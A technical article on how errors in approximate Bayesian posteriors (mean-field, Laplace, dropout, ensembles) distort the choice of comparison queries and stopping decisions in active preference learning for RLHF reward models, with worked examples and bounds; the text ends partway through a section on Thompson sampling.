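# How errors in an approximate posterior distort the choice of preference queries

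## How does a learner use its posterior to choose the next question?

In active preference learning, a computer system learns what a person wants by asking them to compare options, using their earlier answers to choose each new comparison. The system usually produces a reward model, a function that scores options such as robot movements or chatbot replies, with higher scores for those the person prefers. Engineers then train a robot or a language model to earn high scores, and call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

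Human time is the scarce resource. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked contractors to compare pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and a full experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of a person's time. Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that an either-or answer carries at most one bit of information. The choice of comparisons therefore matters a good deal.

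To choose useful comparisons, the system must represent its uncertainty about the reward model. The standard tool is a posterior, the probability distribution over reward models that Bayes' rule gives after the answers so far. A selection rule uses this distribution to choose the next query, a question of the form "which of these two options do you prefer?" For most reward models of practical interest, nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so the system uses an approximation. Errors in the approximation therefore affect which queries the system chooses, and so which data it learns from next.

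*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reported that most practical RLHF for language models drew prompts uniformly at random from a fixed list instead of choosing them. The paper also constructs an example where random sampling is likely to fail. One prompt in a long list depends on a feature that none of the other prompts reveals. A random sample much smaller than the list will very probably miss that prompt, and the fitted reward model then favours the wrong reply to it.

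### From comparisons to a reward model

Most of this work rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores that a reward model gives to options A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 for option A gives 0.73 and a lead of 2.2 gives 0.90, so the formula assumes that people err often when the scores are close and rarely when they are far apart. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can never determine the absolute level of the scores, because the formula uses only the gap between them and adding the same amount to every score leaves every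 prediction unchanged.

The simplest way to fit a reward model is to find the one that makes the recorded answers most probable. This gives a best guess but no measure of its uncertainty. Bayes' rule instead gives every candidate reward model a probability. It multiplies each model's prior probability by the probability the model assigned to the observed answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If one model assigned the observed answer a probability of 0.9 and another assigned it 0.1, the first model's probability relative to the second increases by a factor of nine.

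Learning runs in a loop. The system computes a posterior from the answers so far, and the selection rule scores each query in the pool (the fixed set of unanswered queries). The person answers the top-scoring query, and the system updates the posterior. The pool is usually much larger than the number of answers. For example, a thousand recorded robot movements yield 499,500 possible pairs, while Zhou and Biyik allowed 60 queries per task in their main experiments.

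The rule in this loop is greedy, meaning it considers only the next query, because finding the best whole sequence is computationally intractable. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that, when the rule maximises information, the greedy sequence gathers at least 95 per cent as much information as the best sequence if it has about three times as many queries. The proof assumes a finite pool of queries and ignores any error from sampling the posterior, so the bound is not guaranteed to hold when the approximation is bad.

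### Expected information gain

The selection rule that recurs throughout this literature measures uncertainty by entropy. For a yes/no answer with probability p, the binary entropy is

h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

It is zero when the answer is certain and peaks at 0.693 when p is 0.5. The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms; 0.693 nats make one bit. The expected information gain of a query is the average amount by which its answer would reduce the entropy of the posterior. Taken literally, the definition calls for a fresh posterior for every possible answer to every query in the pool. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided that labour with a rearrangement that needs only predictions about answers:

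expected information gain = h(E[p]) − E[h(p)]

Here p is the probability of the answer "A" under one reward model, and E is the average over the posterior. So h(E[p]) is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and E[h(p)] is the average entropy that would remain if the learner knew which reward model was right.

Suppose that only two reward models are left in contention and that they are equally likely. Three queries show how the formula behaves.

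| Probability of "A" under the two models | E[p] | h(E[p]) | E[h(p)] | Expected gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

When the models predict 0.9 and 0.1, the gain is about 0.37 nats. By Bayes' rule, either answer moves the odds between the two models from 50:50 to 90:10, which cuts the entropy from 0.693 to 0.325 nats. When both models predict 0.5, the answer is just as unpredictable, but the gain is zero because the person chooses at random under either model.

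A learner's uncertainty about an answer has two parts. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more answers would remove, and aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the answers that no amount of data would remove. Charnock, Perreault-Levasseur and Lanusse (2020), in *Bayesian Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with dice. Evidence can help settle whether somebody has weighted the dice, but the outcome of a random throw stays uncertain however well one knows them. In the formula, h(E[p]) contains both kinds and E[h(p)] only the aleatoric kind, as *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) explains for questions put to an expert about causes and effects. Subtracting E[h(p)] from h(E[p]) therefore leaves the epistemic part.

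The subtraction also prevents pointless questions. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a household robot that has to learn how fast to move, anywhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. If it only tries to halve the range of plausible speeds, it will ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which hardly anyone could tell apart. They proved that a query with two identical options is optimal under volume removal, a popular selection rule at the time, although its expected information gain is zero.

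Cruder rules are still common. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on the same answers, had each one pick the likelier winner of every pair, and chose the pairs on which the picks varied most. They called this "a crude approximation" and found that it made performance worse in some tasks. With two models, this rule scores a pair the same whether they predict 0.51 and 0.49 or 0.9 and 0.1, although the expected information gain in the first case is only 0.0002 nats. Zhou and Biyik compared expected information gain with disagreement and with plain entropy under five ways of approximating the posterior. Active selection matched or beat random selection under all five only when it used expected information gain.

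### Substitutes for the exact posterior

The rescaling step in Bayes' rule requires a sum over every possible reward model, which is simple arithmetic when there are only two candidates. For a neural network, every setting of the weights is a candidate, so the sum becomes an integral over thousands or billions of dimensions, which has no closed form. Even approximating the posterior with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over n weights requires a table of n² covariances. The small network in Zhou and Biyik's main experiments has 4,096 weights between its two hidden layers, and the table for those weights alone has about 17 million entries. A language model with seven billion weights would need about 5 × 10¹⁹. Researchers therefore use a few families of approximation.

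The Laplace approximation finds the most probable setting of the weights and centres a Gaussian on it. The curvature of the log-posterior at that point sets the Gaussian's width, so a sharper peak gives a narrower Gaussian. Das and colleagues use much the same curvature to choose queries. Their rule selects the prompt and pair of replies for which the two replies differ most along directions that earlier answers have left poorly constrained.

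Mean-field variational inference approximates the posterior with a simple distribution in which each weight varies independently of the others, and adjusts that distribution's parameters to bring it as close to the posterior as possible. Independence simplifies the calculation but loses any correlations between the weights. For example, if someone's answers show that speed and caution matter equally to them, but not how much, a mean-field posterior cannot represent that link.

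Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. For each prediction, it switches off a random subset of the network's units and treats the resulting network as one draw from the posterior. Zhou and Biyik cite earlier work that found these posteriors to be poor.

An ensemble is a small set of networks, often five, that engineers train separately. They use the disagreement among the networks' predictions as a substitute for posterior uncertainty. The networks differ because they start from different random weights or, as in Christiano and colleagues' system, because each trains on a different resample of the answers. The method does not derive from Bayes' rule, and the evidence about its uncertainty estimates is discouraging for reward models built on language models.

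Sampling methods, the best known of which is Markov chain Monte Carlo, move through the space of weights and, given infinite time, would visit each region exactly in proportion to its posterior probability. Zhou and Biyik ran such a chain over just the last layer of their network. The chain needed more than a thousand steps after every answer, and training took more than 40 times as long as with their own method.

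Their method takes two shortcuts: it restricts learning to 200 directions in the space of weights, usually ones that an initial round of training picked out, and it keeps a Gaussian over those directions, which it updates after each answer. In tests with simulated answers, it predicted preferences at least as well as the alternatives. But the Gaussian has a single peak, so it cannot represent cases where two quite different reward models remain plausible and everything between them has been ruled out.

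The selection step looks the same whichever family supplies the approximate posterior. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), for example, computes a query's Bradley–Terry probability under each ensemble member or dropout draw, then evaluates h(E[p]) − E[h(p)] as if the members or draws were samples from the true posterior. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes ensembles and Bayesian representations as the two main ways to express the epistemic uncertainty that active learning is meant to reduce. Using the formula does not guarantee that the probabilities put into it are right. Liu and colleagues regard obtaining valid uncertainty estimates as a largely open problem when comparisons are collected adaptively from differing annotators.

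### Three faults that look alike

A system can rank a useless query first for several unrelated reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

Inference error is the difference between the approximate posterior and the exact one under the same model, so better computation would correct it without any new answers. If the exact posterior gives equal probability to the two reward models that predict 0.9 and 0.1, but the approximation gives them 99 per cent and 1 per cent, the learner will calculate the query's expected gain as 0.017 nats, less than a twentieth of the true figure. Such an approximation is overconfident, meaning narrower than the evidence warrants.

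A model is misspecified when no setting of it reproduces how the person answers. Computing the posterior exactly would not fix this, because Bayes' rule can only redistribute probability among the candidates the model includes. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes a specific pattern of human error, and *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based learning, warns that irrationality or systematic bias outside that pattern could lead to poor inference. Misclicks are one example. When one option scores 10 points higher than the other, the formula puts the chance of a wrong answer at roughly 1 in 22,000, but people misclick at a rate that does not fall to zero as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10 per cent of answers are random. This raises the probability of a wrong answer to about 5 per cent, so a single slip no longer forces a drastic revision of the scores.

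Pooling several people's answers can cause the same problem. When Zhou and Biyik learned from crowd workers' labels, none of the methods they compared predicted the answers well, which they attributed to mixing workers with different preferences. A sharper posterior over single reward functions would not have fixed this, because no single function describes people who disagree.

Once it has a posterior, the system estimates the averages in the information gain formula from a limited number of draws, which adds noise to the result. If four draws from the 50:50 posterior happen to include one reward model three times and the other once, the estimated gain is 0.29 nats instead of 0.37. More draws shrink the error. Replacing the average with a quick formula also introduces error. Houlsby and colleagues measured this error separately from inference error on a small cancer classification data set.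 For each, they calculated the share of the best available information gain that the system lost by choosing its query with approximate numbers. The quick formula alone lost 0.16 per cent. Approximating the posterior lost about 42 per cent with the Laplace approximation and about 7.5 per cent with expectation propagation, which fits a Gaussian more carefully.

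## How far can an inference error move the choice of the next question?

The information losses that Houlsby and colleagues measured come from one small data set, but a short calculation gives a limit for any reward model with yes-or-no answers. The calculation measures inference error by the total variation distance δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the exact and approximate posteriors give to the same set of reward models. δ is 0 when the two posteriors are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

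### A limit on the damage

Expected information gain, h(E[p]) − E[h(p)], contains two averages over the posterior, and replacing the exact posterior with the approximate one changes both. If a quantity lies in an interval of width R, its averages under the two posteriors differ by at most Rδ.

Since p lies between 0 and 1, E[p] moves by at most δ. The entropy curve h is steepest at its two ends, so a shift of δ does most harm when it starts from 0, where it changes the entropy by h(δ). (This step requires δ to be at most one half.) Since h(p) lies between 0 and ln 2, E[h(p)] moves by at most δ ln 2. Adding the two gives

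|approximate gain − exact gain| ≤ h(δ) + δ ln 2

The selection rule picks the query with the highest approximate gain. At worst, the approximation overestimates that query's gain by the full error bound and underestimates the best query's gain by the same amount. The chosen query's true gain is therefore at most twice the bound below the best query's.

| δ | Bound on the error in one gain (nats) | Bound on the shortfall (nats) |
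|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| 0.01 | 0.063 | 0.126 |
| 0.1 | 0.394 | 0.789 |

A yes/no query can yield at most 0.693 nats of information. At δ = 0.01 the guarantee is useful, because a learner that could have gained 0.5 nats will gain at least 0.37. The permitted shortfall reaches the full 0.693 nats at a δ of about 0.084. Above that, for example at δ = 0.1, the guarantee no longer ensures any gain.

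Neural networks easily pass that point. Suppose the weights are independent and an approximation gets each one's standard deviation wrong by 10 per cent. For one weight, the exact and approximate distributions nearly coincide, but over 4,096 weights the small errors add up and δ is practically 1. The predictions may still be close, and the derivation used only the distribution of p for each query, so δ only needs to be small for that distribution. But calculating even that δ requires the exact posterior.

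### A guarantee for a whole sequence

The bound covers a single query. In *Robustness of Bayesian Pool-based Active Learning Against Prior Misspecification*, Cuong, Ye and Lee (2016) bounded how much a learner loses over a whole sequence of queries when it starts from a slightly wrong prior. A wrong prior is a modelling fault, but the proof only compares two distributions, so it also covers a learner whose current posterior is off by the same amount, provided its later computations are exact. It does not cover a learner that makes a new approximation error after every answer, as most practical systems do.

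The theorem has a condition. Let the utility be the value of having asked a given set of questions when a given hypothesis is true, calculated with the learner's beliefs. The utility must be Lipschitz continuous in those beliefs: if they change by a distance d, the utility may change by at most L times d, for some fixed number L. Cuong and colleagues measure d by adding up the absolute changes in probability over all hypotheses, which gives twice δ. If M is the largest possible utility, and the algorithm achieves at least a fraction α of the best expected utility when its prior is right, then with the wrong prior

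expected utility achieved ≥ α × best expected utility − (α + 1)(L + M) × 2δ

The share of probability that the answers rule out is one utility that qualifies, with L and M both equal to 1. A well-known greedy rule guarantees α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, which makes the penalty about 6.5δ. At δ = 0.01, the learner loses at most 0.065 out of a maximum of 1. At δ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.653, which cancels the whole guarantee. Two different proofs therefore stop being informative at about the same size of error.

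Without the Lipschitz condition, even a tiny error can lead the learner to choose a useless question. Cuong and colleagues construct a case with four hypotheses and two questions, where the utility counts how many hypotheses with non-zero probability an answer eliminates. Under the true prior, only the first two hypotheses are possible, each with probability one half. Only question X separates them. Suppose the learner's prior gives the other two hypotheses a small positive probability. Either question then eliminates two hypotheses, so the learner may well choose question Y and learn nothing, however small that probability is.

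Information gain does not meet the condition either. The information in an answer is minus the logarithm of its probability, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. As a result, reducing δ tenfold in the table above, from 0.01 to 0.001, shrinks the bound only about sevenfold. Yet information gain handles the four-hypothesis case well. With 0.5% probability on each impossible hypothesis, X scores 0.693 nats and Y scores 0.056.

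Wu, Liang and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Expected Information Gain*, abandon expected information gain because it is sensitive to rare events. They replace it with distances between the prior and posterior that do not involve ratios of probabilities. For one bounded distance, they prove that the error in the prior or the likelihood directly controls the error in the utility, with no conditions on the tails. They argue that information gain has no comparable guarantee. Their argument is strongest for measurements with an unlimited range. For a yes/no answer, the total-variation bound already controls the error without such conditions.

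Even for unlimited measurements, the contrast is less sharp than it sounds. *Stability estimates for the expected utility in Bayesian optimal experimental design* (2022) proves that the expected utility converges at a known rate as the error in the likelihood shrinks. *Bayesian optimal experimental design with Wasserstein information criteria* (2025) studies a ratio-free alternative to information gain under Gaussian noise and finds that the bounds for likelihood errors under the two criteria match up to a constant.

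### Errors of shape and errors of scale

All these guarantees depend only on the size of the error, but two errors of similar size can have opposite effects on the choice of question, as a small example shows.

Suppose a learner estimates how much a user values speed and caution in a household robot, using one reward weight for each. The weights are initially independent, each with variance 1.9. The learner then asks roughly five questions that trade one unit of speed against one unit of caution. The answers reduce the uncertainty about the difference between the weights but give no information about their sum. The resulting posterior is close to a Gaussian in which each weight has variance 1 and the correlation between them is 0.9, so their difference has variance 0.2 and their sum has variance 3.8.

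To keep the arithmetic exact, let the answers be graded: the user states how much better one option is, with a noise variance of 1. For this model, Pinsler, Gordon and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Batch Active Learning as Sparse Subset Approximation*, give the expected information gain in closed form:

gain = ½ ln(1 + v/σ²), with v = xᵀΣx

Here x lists the differences between the two options on each feature, Σ is the posterior covariance of the weights, σ² is the noise variance, and v is the learner's variance for the score gap.

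Mean-field inference treats the weights as independent. By its usual criterion, the best approximation gives each weight the variance it would have if the other were known, which is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The table compares this approximation with the exact posterior and with a third distribution that keeps the correlation but multiplies all variances and covariances by 0.19.

| Feature differences (speed, caution) | Exact gain | Mean-field gain | Gain after uniform rescaling |
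|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.784 | 0.161 | 0.272 |
| (1.1, −1.1) | 0.108 | 0.189 | 0.022 |

The first question concerns the sum of the weights, which the learner has little information about. The second repeats a trade-off the learner has already asked about, with slightly larger differences. Mean-field inference ranks the second question higher, so the learner loses 86 per cent of the available gain. Mean-field inference is overconfident about each weight and about their sum, but underconfident about their difference, whose variance it estimates as 0.38 instead of 0.2.

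More answers do not correct the mistake. Each repetition of the second question narrows both mean-field variances equally, so the question with the larger differences is always chosen. After ten repetitions, the mean-field variance of the sum is 0.115, while the true variance is still 3.8.

The rescaled posterior is as overconfident about each weight as the mean-field posterior, yet it leads to the right question. In this linear case the gain rises with v, so multiplying every v by the same number cannot change the order of the questions. The rescaled posterior is slightly further from the exact one in total variation (0.55) than the mean-field posterior is (about 0.51), so total variation does not show which of the two leads to the right question.

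When the answers are yes or no, an error of scale can change which query ranks first. For example, a learner using the Bradley–Terry formula might choose between two queries. The score gap is 1 or −1 with equal probability in the first, and 10 or 0 with equal probability in the second. The second query is better, with an expected information gain of 0.216 nats against 0.111 for the first. If the approximate posterior halves the spread around each average, the gaps become 0.5 or −0.5 in the first query and 7.5 or 2.5 in the second. The gains fall to 0.030 and 0.026, and the order reverses. The overconfident learner has ruled out indifference between the second pair of options, which was the possibility that made the query informative. Understating every spread by the same factor also lowers all the estimated gains, which can lead a system to stop asking too early.

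Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, proved that a Gaussian with independent components, when used to approximate a correlated one in this way, always understates both the variance of the components and the total entropy, though not necessarily to the same degree. They also describe cases where the entropy gap per component vanishes as the number of dimensions grows, while every variance stays too small by a constant factor. Comparing entropies would therefore be a poor way to detect the understated variances.

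Some approximations err in a known direction. *Gradient-Free Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design via Interacting Particle Systems* (Gruhlke, Hanu and colleagues, 2025) approximates the distributions that would follow the next measurement. Approximating the future posterior gives a lower bound on the information gain, and approximating the distribution of the measurements gives an upper bound. These bounds rely on averaging over the correct current beliefs. When the current posterior is wrong, as in the example, the estimated gain can be too low for one question and too high for the other.

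### Missing uncertainty between clusters

Neural networks have a version of the same problem, in which the approximation cannot represent uncertainty where the exact posterior has it. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) studied how the variance of a network's output behaves between two regions where it has data. Their networks had one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

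The first theorem concerns mean-field Gaussian distributions over the weights. Suppose the line between two inputs passes through the origin, and a third input on that line is closer to the origin than either. The variance at the third input cannot exceed the sum of the variances at the other two. The same holds for certain lines that cross a coordinate plane at right angles. The second theorem shows that under Monte Carlo dropout, in the common form that does not drop inputs, the variance is a convex function of the input, so on any line segment it is highest at one of the ends. If the network is confident about two clusters of data joined by a line that the first theorem covers, neither method can make it very uncertain between them along that line. Better training or a different prior cannot help, because the theorems hold for every distribution in the two families.

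The proof starts by holding the first layer fixed, so the output is a constant plus a sum of hidden-unit activations, each multiplied by its own output weight. If the output weights are independent, the variance of this sum is the sum of the separate variances, each proportional to a squared activation. A squared ReLU activation is convex because it is flat at zero and then curves upwards, so the variance, as a sum of convex functions, is also convex. Correlated weights would add covariance terms, which can be negative and could keep the variance low at the data while letting it rise in between. This completes the proof for dropout, where the first layer is fixed. For mean-field distributions, the first layer adds another term, which is not convex but still satisfies the weaker bound in the first theorem.

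To check whether the network or the inference was at fault, Foong and colleagues compared the approximations with two references for the exact posterior. The first was a long run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but slow sampling method. The second was the Gaussian process that the network becomes when its hidden layer is infinitely wide. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, and for numerical data its posterior has a closed form. On a small data set with two clusters, the references agreed closely, and both were markedly less certain between the clusters than at them. The two approximations were as confident between the clusters as at the data.

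Deeper networks are less restricted in principle. With two hidden layers, mean-field distributions and dropout can both match any continuous mean function and any continuous, non-negative variance function as closely as desired. In the mean-field construction, one unit in the second layer represents the desired mean. Another represents the square root of the desired variance, and its output weight has mean 0 and variance 1. Dropout loses this ability at any depth if it also switches off inputs.

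The theorem leaves a gap that matters for preference queries. It concerns the mean and variance at each input separately and does not address the covariance between the outputs for two inputs. A comparison depends on the difference between two scores, whose variance is

Var(r(A) − r(B)) = Var r(A) + Var r(B) − 2 Cov(r(A), r(B))

If two scores each have variance 1, the gap between them has variance 2 when they are uncorrelated and 0.2 when their correlation is 0.9. A network could therefore represent the uncertainty about each option perfectly and still misestimate the variance of the gap by a factor of ten.

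The theorem also does not show that training will find the good distributions. Foong and colleagues trained networks with one to ten hidden layers and compared their standard deviations with those of the infinitely wide reference. Between the clusters, both approximations were often too confident by a factor of about ten, and adding layers did not help. They also started two-layer networks from distributions that already matched the reference, then gradually switched to the normal training objective. The uncertainty between the clusters disappeared again, so the objective causes at least part of the overconfidence.

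### What the missing uncertainty does to selection

Foong and colleagues tested the effect on active learning with a data set on naval propulsion plants, which has 11,934 examples and 14 input features. They started each model with five random examples, then added 50 more, one at a time, always choosing the one with the highest predictive variance. With constant Gaussian noise, this rule gives the same ranking as expected information gain. They retrained the approximate networks from scratch after each addition. For a control version of each model, they added random examples instead. The table shows the error on held-out data, averaged over 20 runs, on a scale where always predicting the average would score about 1.

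| Hidden layers | Exact inference, infinite width: active / random | Mean-field: active / random | Dropout: active / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 / 0.12 | 0.94 / 0.15 | 0.69 / 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.04 / 0.13 | 0.46 / 0.23 | 0.36 / 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04 / 0.15 | 0.35 / 0.28 | 0.38 / 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 / 0.16 | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.45 / 0.47 |

In the first row, the random columns show that the one-layer mean-field network predicts almost as well as exact inference when the examples are random (0.15 against 0.12). When its posterior is used to choose the examples, the network does barely better than guessing the average, so the posterior is good enough for prediction but very poor for choosing examples. The damage shrinks with more layers, but active selection brings a clear improvement in only one case, dropout with three layers, and that improvement is about 10 per cent. With exact inference, active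 selection cuts the error by a factor of three or more.

The data form clusters at different distances from the centre. Exact inference chose examples from the edges of every cluster. The one-layer mean-field network repeatedly sampled distant clusters and took nothing from many others, including all those nearest the centre. At the end, its uncertainty was lowest for central clusters it had never sampled and highest for outer ones it had sampled heavily. Dropout failed differently, because its uncertainty did not fall where it already had many answers, so it kept sampling the same places.

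Foong and colleagues chose this data set because they had already seen active learning fail on it. Most of its variation is along one direction, so many examples lie between others. The case study shows how bad the effect can be and what causes it, but not how common it is. It also used numerical answers rather than preferences.

### Tests with preferences and other selectors

A preference answer makes the posterior lopsided, which the Laplace approximation cannot capture because it is always symmetric. Suppose that option A's score minus option B's has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and that the person then prefers A once. The answer makes negative gaps unlikely but does little to rule out large positive ones. Under the probit formula, which is similar to Bradley–Terry but uses the Gaussian curve, the probability that the gap is negative falls to 10 per cent, and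 the probability that it exceeds 6 is 4.6 per cent. The Laplace approximation gives 20 per cent and 0.3 per cent.

Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020), in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes*, proved that the exact posterior in this setting belongs to a known family of skewed distributions if the prior over scores is a Gaussian process, and found an efficient way to sample from it. They could therefore test the effect of inference alone, keeping the prior, the answer model and the standard selection rules the same. Selection with the exact posterior consistently found good options in fewer comparisons than selection with the Laplace approximation, and took less computing time. However, the aim was to find the best option, which does not require a reward model that is accurate everywhere.

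Even with an exact posterior, each query's score still has to be calculated. One rule values a query by how much its answer is expected to improve the final choice. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (2026) derives an exact version of this rule, which earlier work had only approximated. The paper uses ordinary Gaussian processes and leaves combining the rule with skewed ones for future work.

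More accurate uncertainty estimates do not always lead to better selection. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) compared the predictive variances of several approximations with those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, using 20 labelled and 100 unlabelled examples in each trial. The approximations with more accurate variances did not reliably select better examples, and active selection sometimes did worse than random selection. One possible reason is that variances at single inputs leave out the correlations between inputs. *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty* (Wang, 2020) tested models on a task that depends directly on these correlations, in which the learner picks examples to reduce its uncertainty about a specified set of other inputs. The quality of a model's uncertainty estimates mattered more in this task than in ordinary active learning. Preference queries compare options,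 so they also depend on these correlations.

The training procedure can also change which method looks best. In *Efficacy of Bayesian Neural Networks in Active Learning*, Rakesh and Jain (2021) compared a variational network, an ensemble of five networks and Monte Carlo dropout, mainly on image classification. When each round of training continued from the previous one, the variational network was clearly the most accurate and the ensemble did worse than dropout. They attribute the ensemble's poor result to overfitting and to forgetting earlier data. When every round started from scratch, the ensemble matched the variational network. Each method both chose the examples and made the predictions, so the ranking does not isolate how well each method chose.

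Ziatdinov (2024), in *Active Learning with Fully Bayesian Neural Networks for Discontinuous and Nonstationary Data*, used a sampling method to approximate the posterior of small neural networks. On functions with abrupt jumps, the networks concentrated their queries around the jumps and usually ended with lower errors than Gaussian processes. But the models differed as well as the inference methods, and an ordinary Gaussian process assumes a smooth function, so the lower errors cannot be attributed to better inference alone. Ziatdinov expects that a network trained on the examples a Gaussian process had chosen would not recover the same detail. The paper does not report that experiment, which would help separate the value of the network's choices from the value of its predictions.

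## When does an overconfident posterior stop asking useful questions?

A badly chosen question usually wastes one answer, and later answers can make up for it. Overconfidence can do more lasting damage, because the learner may never collect the answers that would reveal it. The learner may stop asking because it estimates that every query is worthless, or it may keep asking but avoid the queries that would correct its overconfidence.

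### Stopping too early

Every question takes up a person's time, so a learner needs a rule for when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues give each query a penalty in the same units as its expected information gain, and end the session when no query's gain exceeds its penalty. They prove that this rule is optimal. An answer cannot, on average, increase the information that other queries would add, so if no single query's expected gain exceeds its penalty, no series of queries will have an expected gain that exceeds its total penalty. However, the proof assumes that the gains are correct, and an overconfident posterior can understate them.

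Suppose that a learner estimates one reward weight, starting from a Gaussian prior with variance 1. The answers are graded, with noise variance 1, and the two options in each query differ by one unit of the feature. After n answers the exact posterior variance is 1/(n + 1), so the next answer brings

gain = ½ ln(1 + 1/(n + 1))

If the learner asks a query only when it expects to gain more than 0.01 nats of information, it stops once its variance falls below about 0.0202. The table compares exact inference with two approximations that always get the variance wrong by a factor of five.

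| Variance the learner uses | Answers before it stops | Standard deviation it computes | Actual standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 49 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| One fifth of the exact value | 9 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Five times the exact value | 247 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

All three learners stop at the same computed standard deviation, so you can't tell from their own figures which of them is wrong. The overconfident learner's next question would have provided 0.048 nats of information, nearly five times the gain needed to justify asking it, and the 40 questions it never asked would have provided 0.80 nats in total. The underconfident learner wastes 198 questions, but it ends up with a better estimate than it needed.

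Tuning the threshold on cases where the true weights are known can correct a consistent error of this kind. Bıyık and colleagues simulated their users, so they knew the true weights and could set a constant in the cost function to stop questioning roughly when the learned weights stopped getting closer to them. In the example, the same procedure would lower the overconfident learner's threshold from 0.01 to about 0.002 nats, and the learner would again stop after 49 answers. The correction fails if the inference error is larger with real users than with simulated ones.

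With the tuned constant, the rule achieved a near-optimal total of information gain minus cost in all four simulated environments. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the same result, also with simulated users. Neither test shows how inference error affects stopping, because the measure of success includes the gains computed by the learner itself.

An error in the posterior's shape can lead a learner to avoid useful questions and then stop. In the earlier example of speed and caution, the mean-field learner asks only about the difference between the two weights. If it stops when it expects the next answer to provide less than 0.01 nats of information, it stops after 95 questions, although an answer about the sum of the weights would still provide 78 times that amount. With the exact posterior and the same two questions to choose from, the learner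 would stop after 96 answers, 50 about the sum and 46 about the difference, so the length of the session doesn't reveal the problem.

### Thompson sampling

Much of the theory about how a wrong posterior affects data collection concerns bandit problems. In these problems, a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, without knowing their average rewards, and sees only the reward from the arm it chose. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best arm. Regret is linear if it grows in proportion to the number of steps, which means the learner never stops choosing inferior arms, and sublinear if the average loss per step shrinks to zero.

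Thompson sampling draws a set of average rewards, one per arm, from the posterior and chooses the arm with the highest. The chance of choosing an arm therefore equals the posterior probability that it is the best. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) studies what happens when the draws come from an approximate posterior.

In the paper's opening example, arm 1 has an average reward of 0.6 and arm 2 has 0.5. The prior favours arm 2, with means of 0.1 for arm 1 and 0.9 for arm 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. One approximation made the posterior too narrow by multiplying its exact covariance by 0.3², and another made it too wide by multiplying the covariance by 4.5². Over 1,000 simulations of 100 steps, both had more regret than exact Thompson sampling, and the narrow one mostly chose the worse arm. The chance of choosing arm 1, calculated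 from the paper's set-up, shows why this happened.

| Situation | Exact | Covariance × 0.3² | Covariance × 4.5² |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 13% | 0.008% | 40% |
| Arm 2's average known, arm 1 never tried | 21% | 0.4% | 43% |

With the wide approximation, Thompson sampling soon tries arm 1 but is slow to settle on it. After 50 typical rewards from each arm, it would choose the worse arm about 29 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for exact Thompson sampling.

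Neither mistake is permanent in this example. Under the narrow approximation, the learner still has about a 1 in 260 chance of trying arm 1 at each step until it does, so it will try it eventually. The wide approximation also narrows as rewards come in. Regret grows linearly only if the error is less regular than these two.

### How a small error can cause a permanent loss

Phan and colleagues measure inference error by the α-divergence. If p and q are the densities of the exact posterior P and the approximation Q, it is

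D_α(P, Q) = (1 − ∫ p(m)^α q(m)^(1−α) dm) / (α(1 − α))

where m is the list of average rewards. At α = 0 and α = 1 the formula divides by zero, and its limits there are the two directions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The value of α determines which errors count most. At 0 or below, the divergence becomes very large when Q gives substantial probability to something that P almost rules out. At 1 or above, it becomes very large when Q almost rules out something that P treats as plausible. Variational inference minimises the version with α = 0, so it pays little for leaving possibilities out.

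The paper's second theorem shows that, for any α below 1, an arbitrarily small error can keep the learner from ever trying the better arm. Suppose arm 1's reward equals arm 2's reward plus an unknown bonus, which may be negative, and that the bonus is independent of arm 2's average under the prior. Trying arm 2 then gives no information about the bonus. If the exact posterior probability that arm 2 is better starts at 0.99, it will still be 0.99 after a million trials of arm 2.

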